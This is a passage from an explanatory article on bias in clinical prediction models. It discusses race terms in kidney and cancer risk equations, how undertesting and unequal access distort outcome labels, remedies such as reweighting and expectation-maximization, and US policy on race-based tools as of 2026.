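| Went into hospital the next year | 9.8% | 9.1% |

The researchers measured socioeconomic status by household income and wealth. In a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an association that runs through another variable from the rest, lower status accounted for an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in hospital admissions among non-Western patients. After accounting for age, sex and status, migration background had no statistically significant association with admission. But even slight confounding, equivalent to a correlation of −0.1 between the unexplained parts of status and admission, would eliminate the effect of status. The data had no measure of access to care, and the researchers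 left out education because too many values were missing.

The main model used age, sex, socioeconomic status and 32 groups of diagnoses. Most measures slightly favoured non-Western patients. The model classified 70.6% of them correctly, compared with 67.8% of Dutch patients, and 18.7% of those it flagged were admitted to hospital, compared with 18.2%. But it missed a slightly larger share of admissions among non-Western patients (34.9% against 33.3%). The test set included roughly 420 admissions in this group, so the 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. A version based on prescriptions instead of diagnoses did slightly better for Dutch patients. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions by choosing a different measure or a different set of inputs.

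Parsons and colleagues trained separate models to predict admission for non-Western patients and the comparison group. A cancer diagnosis raised the predicted risk considerably more for non-Western patients, while a group of unstable chronic conditions had almost the same weight in both models. Cancer was also recorded less often among non-Western patients (2.6% compared with 5.6%), although they were younger on average.

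Late diagnosis is one possible explanation, since some migrant groups are less likely to take part in Dutch cancer screening. Suppose the risk of admission is 15% for early cancer and 45% for advanced cancer. If 20% of Dutch patients with cancer and 40% of non-Western patients with cancer have advanced disease, their average risks are 21% and 27%. If their records list only "cancer", the two groups would have different risks for the same recorded diagnosis because their cancers differ in stage. The researchers suggest dividing the diagnosis by severity.

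The study can't confirm this explanation because its data did not include cancer stage. Types of cancer and other illnesses may also differ between the groups. If the explanation is right, a model trained on everyone should underestimate the risk for non-Western patients with cancer, so cancer should play a larger part in the admissions it misses among non-Western patients. The researchers found that it played a smaller part, which they attribute partly to how few non-Western patients had a cancer diagnosis.

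The non-Western category is also difficult to interpret because it combines people from ten countries of origin and includes those born in the Netherlands to a parent from one of them. Parsons and colleagues cite research in which second-generation migrants knew as much about cervical screening as people without a migration background, but differed in their knowledge of breast and bowel screening. Separating the countries would make the comparison more meaningful but less precise, because the 1,665 non-Western patients admitted to hospital would average about 167 per country, before any division by generation or sex.

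## Whether models should use race or access to care as inputs

If a recorded cancer diagnosis implies a higher risk of hospital admission for one group than for another, developers can give a model each patient's group and let it learn the difference. When the groups are racial, many doctors object. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that race adjustments in clinical algorithms may steer attention and resources towards White patients. A race term can also make the effects of poverty or poor care look like biological traits of Black people. Genetics gives little support to that interpretation because, as KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out, ancestry correlates poorly with the usual racial categories.

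Many researchers who defend race terms agree that race is a social category. They argue that records describe some groups less accurately than others, so a model that ignores race will get those groups' risks wrong. When the model includes it, race stands in for whatever the record omits, such as years without a doctor.

### The race term in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it means infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. In the study behind MDRD, an equation introduced around 2000, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than White participants with the same GFR. The developers added a multiplier for Black patients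 to correct for this, as *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* explains. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the multiplier raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2% in MDRD and by 15.9% in a later equation, CKD-EPI. For CKD-EPI:

Black patient's estimate = estimate from creatinine, age and sex × 1.159

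The multiplier mattered most near an estimate of 20, the level at which American patients who aren't yet on dialysis start earning waiting time for a transplant. A Black woman whose blood test implied 18 received a result of 20.9, too high to qualify until the unmultiplied figure fell to 17.3. If it fell by 2 points a year, she would start earning time about 16 months later than a White woman of the same age with the same test results.

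### Giving back lost waiting time

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and in 2021 recommended an equation without race. According to SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, race-based formulas have been banned in transplant listing since July 2022. Since January 2023, transplant programmes have also had to look for Black candidates whose estimate was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it, and backdate their waiting time to the date of that test.

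Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect on 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received credits by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate among other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined gradually at the same pace. The study compares trends before and after the policy, so something else that changed for Black candidates in early 2023 could have contributed to the increase.

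Many people who might have lost waiting time got none back. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Khazanchi suggested that some had learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, and that some transplant centres lacked the resources to trace old test results held by other health systems. Of the 274 eligible Black patients in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 received a credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. A remedy that depends on old blood tests probably helps patients least if they had the most trouble seeing a doctor.

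### Was the race term inaccurate?

The credits show that patients lost waiting time because of the race term, but not that the term made the estimates less accurate. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue that the old equations were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that dropping race makes Black patients look sicker than they are. *CYSTATIN C* likewise describes the 2021 equation's estimates as too low for Black people and slightly too high for everyone else.

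Studies disagree about how much accuracy is lost when race is removed from equations that estimate glomerular filtration rate (GFR). *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Inker and colleagues found a refitted equation without race agreed with measured GFR about as well as before, while Hsu and colleagues found larger errors. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) objects that the new equation would remove a kidney disease diagnosis from a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults.

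If the estimate of a patient's kidney function is too high, a doctor may refer her for a transplant too late, and if it is too low, the doctor may cut the dose of a drug she needs. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might want to give more kidneys to Black patients, but say they should weigh that choice openly instead of using an equation that understates kidney function.

Their objection is a reason not to treat the race-free creatinine equation as neutral. It is a weaker reason to bring the multiplier back, because laboratories can measure cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter. Hsu and colleagues found that race was unrelated to the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C. Using cystatin C also avoids the question of which multiplier to use for a patient with one Black parent.

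### When family history means different things

No blood test can replace what a patient knows about her relatives' illnesses. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 Black and White adults aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black. Most had joined a cancer study at community health centres in twelve southern states. Participants reported whether a parent or full sibling had had colorectal cancer, and the researchers checked who developed the disease within ten years.

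| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history, relative to those without one | 0.98 | 1.74 |

A reported family history was therefore a clear warning sign for White participants and told doctors almost nothing about Black participants. The researchers then built two models with the inputs of an existing federal risk tool, such as age, smoking and past screening. One ignored race. The other added race and let family history have a different weight in each group:

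log odds of cancer = α + β × history + γ × Black + δ × (history × Black) + other inputs

History and Black are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Compared with a White person who reported no family history, the odds were 1.80 times as high for a White person who reported one, 1.38 times as high for a Black person who reported none, and about 1.4 times as high for a Black person who reported one. The race-blind model had to use a single multiplier for family history, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants.

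Adding race barely changed how well the model ranked people by risk. Among participants set aside for testing, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and stayed about the same for White participants. Calibration improved more clearly, since the race-blind model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. If doctors screened the highest-scoring half of participants, 66.1% of those screened would be Black under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the model with race.

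Zink and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to poorer recording of family history among Black participants, but missing reports alone can't explain such a large difference. Suppose a true family history multiplies risk by 1.74 in both groups, and 10% of Black participants have one but only 5.9% report it. About 4% of those who report none would have an unreported family history, which would raise that group's average risk by about 3%. The ratio would fall from 1.74 to 1.69, still far above 0.98.

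Mistaken reports of family history could distort the results more, for example if a relative had a different cancer. Black participants who knew their family history may also have had better access to doctors, and so a lower risk for other reasons. Chance could also contribute, because each group's estimate depends on only about 45 cancers among people who reported a family history.

The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk whatever the cause, so the case for including race does not depend on fully explaining the difference. Most of the change in who would be screened probably comes from the higher risk of Black participants without a reported history, who greatly outnumber those with one. The researchers link that higher risk to several causes, including screening, access to care and environment. In this case, a race term that mainly measures social disadvantage would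 lead to more care for Black patients.

### How much patients gain from a race term

Other studies have found that race improves predictions for minority patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) reported this for 4,230 patients after surgery. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) presents diabetes models built from age and body mass index. Its data come from a national survey that gives participants blood tests, so the outcome labels depend less on whether someone has a doctor.

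They assumed that screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk exceeds 1.5%. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimated a risk of 1.15%, but the observed rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2%. Using this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed screening that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have been screened when it was not worthwhile.

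The later review by Coots and colleagues suggests that these errors are less serious. It assigned a fixed benefit to each detected case and a fixed cost to each test, and estimated that adding race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. This calculation is deliberately simple and leaves out the stigma that a race term might cause. The models with and without race gave 94% of people the same recommendation. Most of the others had risks near 1.5%, where the benefit and cost of a test are nearly equal. A poorly calibrated model can therefore do little harm when a test is low-cost and most people get it anyway, but that conclusion would not carry over to a scarce treatment.

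### When a race term learns from unequal care

Adding race can make a model worse if the outcome labels are biased, as Zink and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier infection example, a model that could identify the undertested group gave it lower scores because doctors had found fewer of its infections.

Selection can cause a similar error even when the outcome is clear, such as death. An American Heart Association score for heart failure patients, which informs decisions about intensive and specialist care, gives Black patients a lower risk because they died in hospital less often in the training data. Coots and colleagues suggest that unequal access might explain this. Patients who have already seen one of a hospital's cardiologists are more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and earlier research found racial gaps in who had seen one. The Black patients who were admitted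 may therefore have had unusually good access to care and a lower risk. At a hospital that mainly serves poor patients, the same race term could make the score underestimate the risk of sicker Black patients.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) tested what race adds to a model of doctors' admission decisions. They trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, with and without race as an input. The other inputs were age, sex, arrival details, vital signs, triage urgency and the patient's main complaint.

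| Group | Share admitted | Average change in predicted admission after adding race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 points |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 points |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 point |

Adding race as an input hardly changed overall performance, raising the AUC from 0.838 to 0.839. When the researchers repeated patients' records so that every group was the same size, adding race still raised predictions for White patients and lowered them for Black and Hispanic patients. When they shuffled the race labels, these changes nearly disappeared.

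The label was whether doctors admitted the patient, and the data can't show who needed admission. Black and Hispanic patients may have had fewer other illnesses, which the model did not include, or doctors may have sent home people they should have admitted. A manager who wants to know how many beds to prepare could reasonably use the model with race. A doctor who used it to decide whom to admit might repeat an old bias. (Licoppe and colleagues call several of these effects large, but their effect sizes imply a spread of only about 2 to 4 percentage points, far narrower than the range of risk among emergency patients, so the label says little about how much a patient's score would change.)

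### Insurance, neighbourhood and visits as inputs

If race stands in for social conditions, developers could use those conditions directly. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease, leave out race and include a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code. According to Coots and colleagues, the equations' developers report good calibration for Black adults. One analysis found that about 17 million American adults would lose eligibility for statins or blood pressure drugs if PREVENT replaced the older race-based equations, and that Black adults would lose eligibility more often than White adults. But the older equations overestimated risk in every group, so many of these people may not need the drugs.

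Whether using race or access to care as an input helps depends heavily on the outcome label. In an invented example, half the patients are uninsured, and all patients' records are otherwise identical. Uninsured patients are more likely to have diabetes, but doctors diagnose a smaller share of their cases.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of diabetes | 10% | 16% |
| Share of cases that doctors diagnose | 90% | 45% |
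| Blood test for everyone, model without insurance | 13% | 13% |
| Blood test for everyone, model with insurance | 10% | 16% |
| Diagnosis codes, model without insurance | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Diagnosis codes, model with insurance | 9.0% | 7.2% |

Adding insurance status as an input raises uninsured patients' scores to their true risk when the labels come from a blood test given to everyone, but lowers their scores when the labels come from diagnosis codes, even though uninsured patients are the sicker group. If a clinic used the model trained on diagnosis codes and tested everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, it would invite all the patients if the model left out insurance status, but only the insured patients if the model included it.

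The number of past visits is an especially risky input for a model that predicts diagnoses or spending, because the model will tend to predict low need for patients with few visits. If the outcome is death, or the result of a test that everyone takes, the number of visits can instead help the model distinguish blanks in the record that suggest good health from blanks that may only reflect a lack of care.

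Insurance and neighbourhood are both crude measures of access. A lawyer and a cleaner in the same ZIP code, for example, get the same deprivation score. In the colorectal cancer study, family history remained a weaker predictor for Black participants after the researchers accounted for education, household income and insurance. Asking patients whether they have put off care, as the All of Us survey did, would measure barriers to care more directly, but most hospital records don't contain the answer.

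### Does removing race change outcomes?

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a tool that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is at least 2%, the tool recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used whether a child was Black as an input. A 2022 version replaced race with the length of the fever and any previous infection.

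The new version made sensitivity significantly more equal between Black and other children. It added a recommendation for a catheter for 27 of 112 Black children and removed it for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35.

To find out whether children would be better off, the researchers built a decision tree that followed each child through testing, antibiotics and possible complications. They gave every ending a utility, a score for how good it is, and weighted these scores by their probabilities:

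Expected utility = Σ (probability of an ending × its utility)

The average was almost the same for the old version (0.9504) and the new one (0.9499). The gap between Black and other children narrowed from 0.0151 to 0.0068, which the researchers report as statistically insignificant. They conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The gap fell by more than half, and the reported change (0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027) would normally be statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the published p-value of 0.44. The utilities were also based on the dollar costs that families or insurers might pay, so they may not reflect pain and worry well. And because the new version added two inputs when it dropped race, the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing race. Still, the result suggests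 that a developer may be able to drop race with little loss in performance if better clinical information is available to replace it.

### Practice and US rules in late 2026

KFF's review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of American medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area have dropped race from four algorithms, and that 721 patients there moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the switch to a race-free equation.

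*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) notes that adoption remains uneven even for the kidney equation. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions too. The California Health Care Foundation says race-based tools remain in use partly because doctors, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the process.

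Federal law restricts discrimination by these tools but does not ban race as an input. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, hospitals and insurers covered by the law must make reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule covers simple flowcharts as well as machine learning models, and organisations had until May 2025 to comply with these two duties. They do not have to identify tools that use only other inputs, such as insurance, neighbourhood deprivation or past visits, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to those tools.

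In a 2026 rule, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the department has since narrowed another protection by ending the disparate impact test under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Under that test, a policy could count as discrimination if it harmed one racial group more than others without good reason, even if no one intended the harm. The test could have applied to a race-blind model that misses Black patients because their records are incomplete. Its removal may make using race as an input look legally riskier than a race-blind model's errors, because the use of race is visible in the model's design.

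Hospitals may therefore have to make more of these decisions themselves. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) gives their leaders criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model, and discusses how far its advice still applies as federal requirements narrow.

A hospital that drops race from a model still needs to know its patients' race to check whether the new version works equally well across racial groups. Such checks are becoming harder. Medicare officials stopped collecting some data on race and ethnicity in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that leaving these data out of mortality calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse even if their care stayed the same.

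## Correcting for unequal access in models and in care

Adding or removing race as an input changes how a model uses the information in a patient's record, but it can't supply the result of a blood test the patient never had. Developers and health systems have other remedies, and each fixes only some of the problems that unequal access causes.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
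|---|---|---|
| Few training patients resemble the group | More data on such patients, or reweighting | Unrecorded diagnoses |
| Known conditions are missing from the record | Linked records, or asking patients what conditions they have | Conditions nobody has found |
| Untested patients count as healthy | Estimated labels, or more testing | Errors wherever the estimates rest on false assumptions |
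| The label measures spending instead of illness | A different label | Undiagnosed illness |
| Patients are sicker because care came late | Earlier care | Damage already done |

A developer who trains only on patients with good records, and so leaves out people with poor access to care, may build a model that suits only the patients who remain. *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* (2023) compared diabetes models trained on patients with continuous records and on patients with patchy ones. The models trained on continuous records performed very well on similar patients but much worse on patients with patchy records. The models trained on patchy records did better on the patient population as a whole.

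### Reweighting the training patients

Reweighting makes some training patients count more than others, so that the training data resemble the patients a hospital actually serves. The importance weight for a patient with covariates x is:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Here p_source(x) is how common those covariates are in the training data, and p_target(x) is how common they are among the hospital's patients. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training patients who are younger than the hospital's.

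| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training patients | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the hospital's patients | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| Have diabetes | 5% | 20% |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 4% | 10% |

Weighting raises the share of training patients with diabetes from 9.5% to 14%, the true rate at the hospital. The correction makes estimates somewhat less precise because they now depend heavily on the 300 older patients. The weighted data carry about as much information as 700 unweighted patients would.

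But the model learns from recorded diagnoses, and doctors have diagnosed only half of the older patients who have diabetes. Weighting corrects the age mix, but the weighted rate of recorded diabetes is 7.6%, little more than half the true rate. Each older patient with undiagnosed diabetes now counts as two healthy people. Weights based on the record can't fix this, because a patient with undiagnosed diabetes gets the same weight as a healthy patient with the same record.

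Chang and colleagues suggest reweighting as one response to undertesting when groups differ in P(X). Reweighting can correct how a model ranks patients but still leave its risk scores too low. In the earlier example of moderate and severe disease, doctors missed 75% of urgent cases in the higher-risk group, which made severe patients look slightly safer than moderate ones. If a developer reweights the data so that each group supplies half the patients at each severity, the risk in the labels is 12.5% for moderate disease and 25% for severe disease. Severe patients rank first again, but the true risks are higher, at 20% and 40%. A hospital with a fixed number of places could use this ranking, but a hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would treat nobody, even though the severe patients' true risk exceeds that threshold.

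### Estimating results for patients nobody tested

To repair the labels themselves, Chang and Wiens adapted expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. It alternates between estimating the hidden values and refitting the model to those estimates. Their version has four steps:

1. Train a risk model on the tested patients. Train a second model that uses covariates and patient group to estimate t̂, the chance that doctors test a patient.
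2. Give every patient a working label, Q. Tested patients keep their results, 0 or 1. Untested patients get the risk model's current estimate, such as 0.30, instead of 0.
3. Retrain the risk model on everyone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the model minimises this sum over all patients:

Σ [L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(Ỹ, ŷ × t̂)]

ŷ is the new predicted risk, Ỹ is the original label, and L is cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label. The first term pulls each prediction towards the working label. The second compares the original label with the chance that the patient is both sick and tested. For an untested patient this label is 0, so the second term pushes her predicted risk down, and it pushes harder if doctors usually test patients like her.

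Suppose an untested patient has a working label of 0.30. If the model could fit her alone, her new estimate would be 0.29 when doctors test 10% of similar patients and 0.24 when they test 90%. By contrast, ordinary training on the original labels underestimates risk most where testing is rare. Chang and Wiens added the second term to counter that error.

The formula also affects calibration. A positive test appears in both terms, so every case that doctors found counts twice. If doctors tested everyone and 20% of patients with a given record were sick, the model would predict a risk of 33% (0.4 divided by 1.2). This would not change the ranking of patients, but a hospital would have to recalibrate the scores before choosing a threshold.

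### Results in simulations and in sepsis

Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated patients, using 20,000 for training. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients. One group was half as likely as the other to be sick but twice as likely to be tested. The researchers repeated the experiment with many relationships between covariates and disease.

They measured the AUC and the ROC gap. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the ROC gap is the area between two groups' curves. A gap of zero means both groups have the same sensitivity at any given false positive rate.

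Training on the original labels gave a median AUC of 0.657. Expectation-maximization, the new method, raised it to 0.787, although training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815. But the new method had better worst-case results. Its lowest AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients, and its largest ROC gap was 0.060, compared with 0.083.

The method's benefit depended on which patients went untested. When doctors tested the sicker group more often, the method reduced the ROC gap no better than several alternatives, which fits the earlier finding that undertesting a lower-risk group does little harm to a model's ranking of patients. No method closed the gap well when tests were rare, and training on the tested patients alone was enough when tests were common.

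The second experiment used records of 5,301 Black and White patients in intensive care. The task was to use the first three hours of data to predict sepsis in the next eight. About 90% of these patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as correct. They then invented rules for which patients doctors would test and used those rules to hide some of the outcomes.

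In the setting described in most detail, expectation-maximization had a median AUC of 0.620. The next best method reached 0.593, and a model trained on the correct labels reached 0.633. Expectation-maximization came close to the model trained on correct labels, but even that model performed poorly. Expectation-maximization had a median ROC gap of 0.105, and three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps, though one of those three had an AUC of 0.342, which is worse than chance. The experiment used real patients but simulated the undertesting, so it is still unknown how the method performs under doctors' actual testing habits.

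### What the method assumes

Expectation-maximization can estimate an untested patient's risk only from tested patients with similar records. This requires the record to contain everything that affects both the disease and the decision to test. It also requires that patients with the same covariates have the same risk regardless of group, and that doctors test at least some patients of every kind. Chang and Wiens note that their method can't learn about patients who have no chance of being tested.

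Poor access makes all of these conditions less likely to hold. If an untested patient is sicker than her record suggests because she put off care, an estimate based on tested patients with the same record will be too low. The estimate can also be too high when doctors order tests for patients who look unwell in ways the record doesn't mention, because untested patients with the same record are then healthier than the tested ones. Someone who has never been to the hospital has no record, so the method can't estimate her risk.

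*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by modeling care in which fewer patients reach each stage. For example, a doctor examines a patient, orders a mammogram if something seems wrong, and orders a biopsy if the mammogram looks suspicious. Only the last stage reveals the outcome. The model assumes that a doctor estimates the patient's risk and sends her to the next stage if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Doctors' estimates can differ between patients with the same record, because a doctor may notice slurred speech that nobody writes down. The researchers fit the model to the decisions and the known outcomes together, so the decisions provide information about what the record omits.

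In simulations, this model predicted hidden outcomes with an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.743 for the best ordinary model, and its calibration error was about a quarter as large. The simulated doctors behaved exactly as the model assumes, which favours the model. The researchers also applied it to emergency visits at a Boston hospital, where the data include deaths only among admitted patients. They estimated that the threshold for entering intensive care was a 5.1% risk of death for women and 4.5% for men, a small difference that they could not explain. The threshold assumption suits a doctor choosing whom to admit much better than a patient who goes home because of the bill.

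Researchers who study recovery after cardiac arrest doubt that missing labels can be filled in this way at all. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, and the decision depends on the same judgement that the model is meant to assist. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues that the assumptions needed to infer these outcomes are hard to justify, and instead uses experts' opinions on what would probably have happened if life support had continued. For most diseases, a hospital can test some of the people it would normally leave out, which is a better check than expert opinion.

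### Separating direct and indirect effects

Even when the labels are correct, a developer may want to know how a patient's group affects a prediction. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible routes into three. It sorts the data into the patient's group, an outcome, the clinical record (such as diagnoses, drugs and tests) and background variables, which include other demographic facts, earlier illnesses and the number of visits per year.

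Let p(a, b) be the share of patients who would have the outcome if they belonged to group a but had the records they would have had in group b. Then:

Direct effect = p(1, 0) − p(0, 0)

Indirect effect = p(1, 0) − p(1, 1)

The direct effect is the part of the gap that group membership causes even when the record stays the same, as when a doctor reads the same symptoms differently in a man and a woman. The indirect effect is the part that group membership causes by changing the record. The spurious effect is the part that arises because background variables differ between the groups.

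Suppose a model flags 20% of patients if everyone belongs to group 0, 26% if they all switch to group 1 but keep their records, and 21% if their records change too. The direct effect is 6 percentage points (26 − 20) and the indirect effect is 5 (26 − 21). Under this definition, we subtract the indirect effect from the direct effect, so a simple comparison would show a gap of 1 point, apart from any spurious effect.

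Kashyap and colleagues estimated these effects for four diseases, first in the records and then in an ordinary model's predictions. The schizophrenia data came from Medicaid claims in 11 states, and the rest came from one large medical centre. The researchers then tried about ten ways to make the models fairer.

| Disease and groups | Direct effect in the records | Direct effect in the model | A method that removed it | AUC with that method | Highest AUC |
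|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, women and men | 0.3 points | 7.3 points | Resampling | 0.809 | 0.814 |
| Lupus, women and men | −0.2 points | −3.8 points | Dropping inputs that differ most between the sexes | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Type 2 diabetes, White and Black patients | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | Penalising the effects during training | 0.689 | 0.743 |
| Schizophrenia, White and Black patients | 1.8 points | 12.0 points | Choosing inputs that predict well but differ little by race | 0.758 | 0.759 |

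No method was best for every disease, and simple choices of inputs sometimes worked better than methods designed for causal fairness. For heart attacks, resampling (which averages predictions over a fairer distribution of groups and records) removed the direct effect with almost no loss of performance, but reduced the indirect effect only from 15.3 to 10.7 points. Dropping the inputs that differed most between the sexes reduced the indirect effect to 2.7 points, but lowered the AUC to 0.695. Enforcing equalized odds produced an AUC of 0.479, which is worse than random guessing. For lupus, the model without any demographic inputs was the most accurate, but its direct effect was more than twice that of the ordinary model.

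The researchers conclude that ordinary models add bias that is not in the records. Part of this added bias may come from how they measured it. They converted predictions to yes or no at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, which can flag far more people than have the disease. If 2% of patients have a heart attack and the model flags 30%, the same relative difference between groups is fifteen times larger in percentage points.

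The direction of the indirect effects is also uncertain. Under the published formula, a positive value means that records typical of group 0 lead to more diagnoses. The study's diabetes and schizophrenia results are interpreted this way, but its positive value for heart attacks is interpreted the opposite way. Its heart attack totals also add the direct and indirect effects, where the formula would subtract one from the other.

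Estimates with many inputs are also imprecise. In simulations with 750 clinical features and 10,000 patients, the estimated direct effect was off by 79% on average. Keeping only the one-fifth of the features that best predicted the outcome reduced the error to 46%, and to 11% with 50,000 patients.

### Are doctor visits a confounder?

Kashyap and colleagues treat healthcare utilization as a confounder, a variable that is linked to the group and affects the outcome but is not a result of group membership. They use visits as a rough proxy for social conditions missing from the data, including access to care and trust in it. But they also write that disparities in access and trust can lead to disparities in utilization. If a Black patient goes to the doctor less often because earlier doctors dismissed her, her visits are a mediator, part of the path from group to outcome, and should be grouped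 with the clinical record.

Treating visit frequency as a confounder or as a mediator can change the whole result. Suppose 20% of Black patients and 20% of White patients have a disease. Doctors find 90% of cases among people who visit often and 50% among everyone else. If 70% of White patients and 50% of Black patients visit often, the records show the disease in 15.6% of White patients and 14.0% of Black patients. If visit frequency is treated as a confounder, the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole gap of 1.6 points is spurious. If it is treated as a mediator, the whole gap is indirect. The records are identical in both cases, so researchers cannot use them to choose between the two, however much data they have.

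In the All of Us study by Zink and colleagues, Black and Hispanic participants reported worse access to care than White participants. This makes it hard to treat healthcare visits as unrelated to the consequences of race, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in access comes from how providers treat patients and how much from neighbourhood or income.

Counting visits toward the spurious effect mattered less in practice than the word "spurious" suggests, because for schizophrenia Kashyap and colleagues made that effect a secondary target on the grounds that it might reflect unequal utilization. The danger is greater for a developer who follows the same scheme but corrects only direct and indirect effects, since the harm from missed visits would then remain in the model. Running the analysis with visits as a confounder and again as a mediator would at least show whether the conclusions depend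 on that choice.

### What insurance expansions did to testing

Chang and colleagues want better access to care, which would reduce covariate differences between groups. They also want doctors to test equally sick patients at equal rates, which would correct labels even if the groups stayed different. Insurance reforms offer some evidence on whether wider coverage achieves either goal. In Cole and colleagues' health center study, Medicaid expansion was associated with better control of blood pressure and glucose, but the evidence on testing is weaker.

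*Did Medicaid expansion close African American-white health care disparities nationwide?*, a review of research up to 2021, includes a study by Menon and colleagues that compared states that expanded Medicaid with other states. More low-income adults reported ever having had an HIV test after expansion, but the difference between Black and White adults did not change significantly. For depression around pregnancy, *Improved depression screening and treatment among low-income pregnant and postpartum women* found significant gains mostly among White women, whose first-trimester screening rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. Screening six months after birth rose by 13.8 points among American Indian and Alaska Native women. A reform that benefits only some groups can make the labels more unequal, even though more women get screened.

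Bronsard, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive service use among Medicaid expansion adults, 2014–2019*, followed 29.6 million people who had joined Medicaid through the expansion. They used insurance claims to count how many received at least one of twelve preventive services, mostly screening tests, each year.

| Group | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26.1% | 32.5% |
| Black | 24.5% | 30.8% |
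| Hispanic | 22.1% | 29.0% |
| White | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 18.4% | 24.8% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Black and Hispanic members received more of these services than White members, and their rates rose faster. The study can't show that coverage caused the rise, because it has no comparison with people outside the programme and guidelines for some tests changed during these years. Screening for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections was most common among Black and Hispanic members, while lung cancer screening was most common among White members. A developer using these claims could therefore find the most complete labels for HIV in one group and for lung cancer in another.

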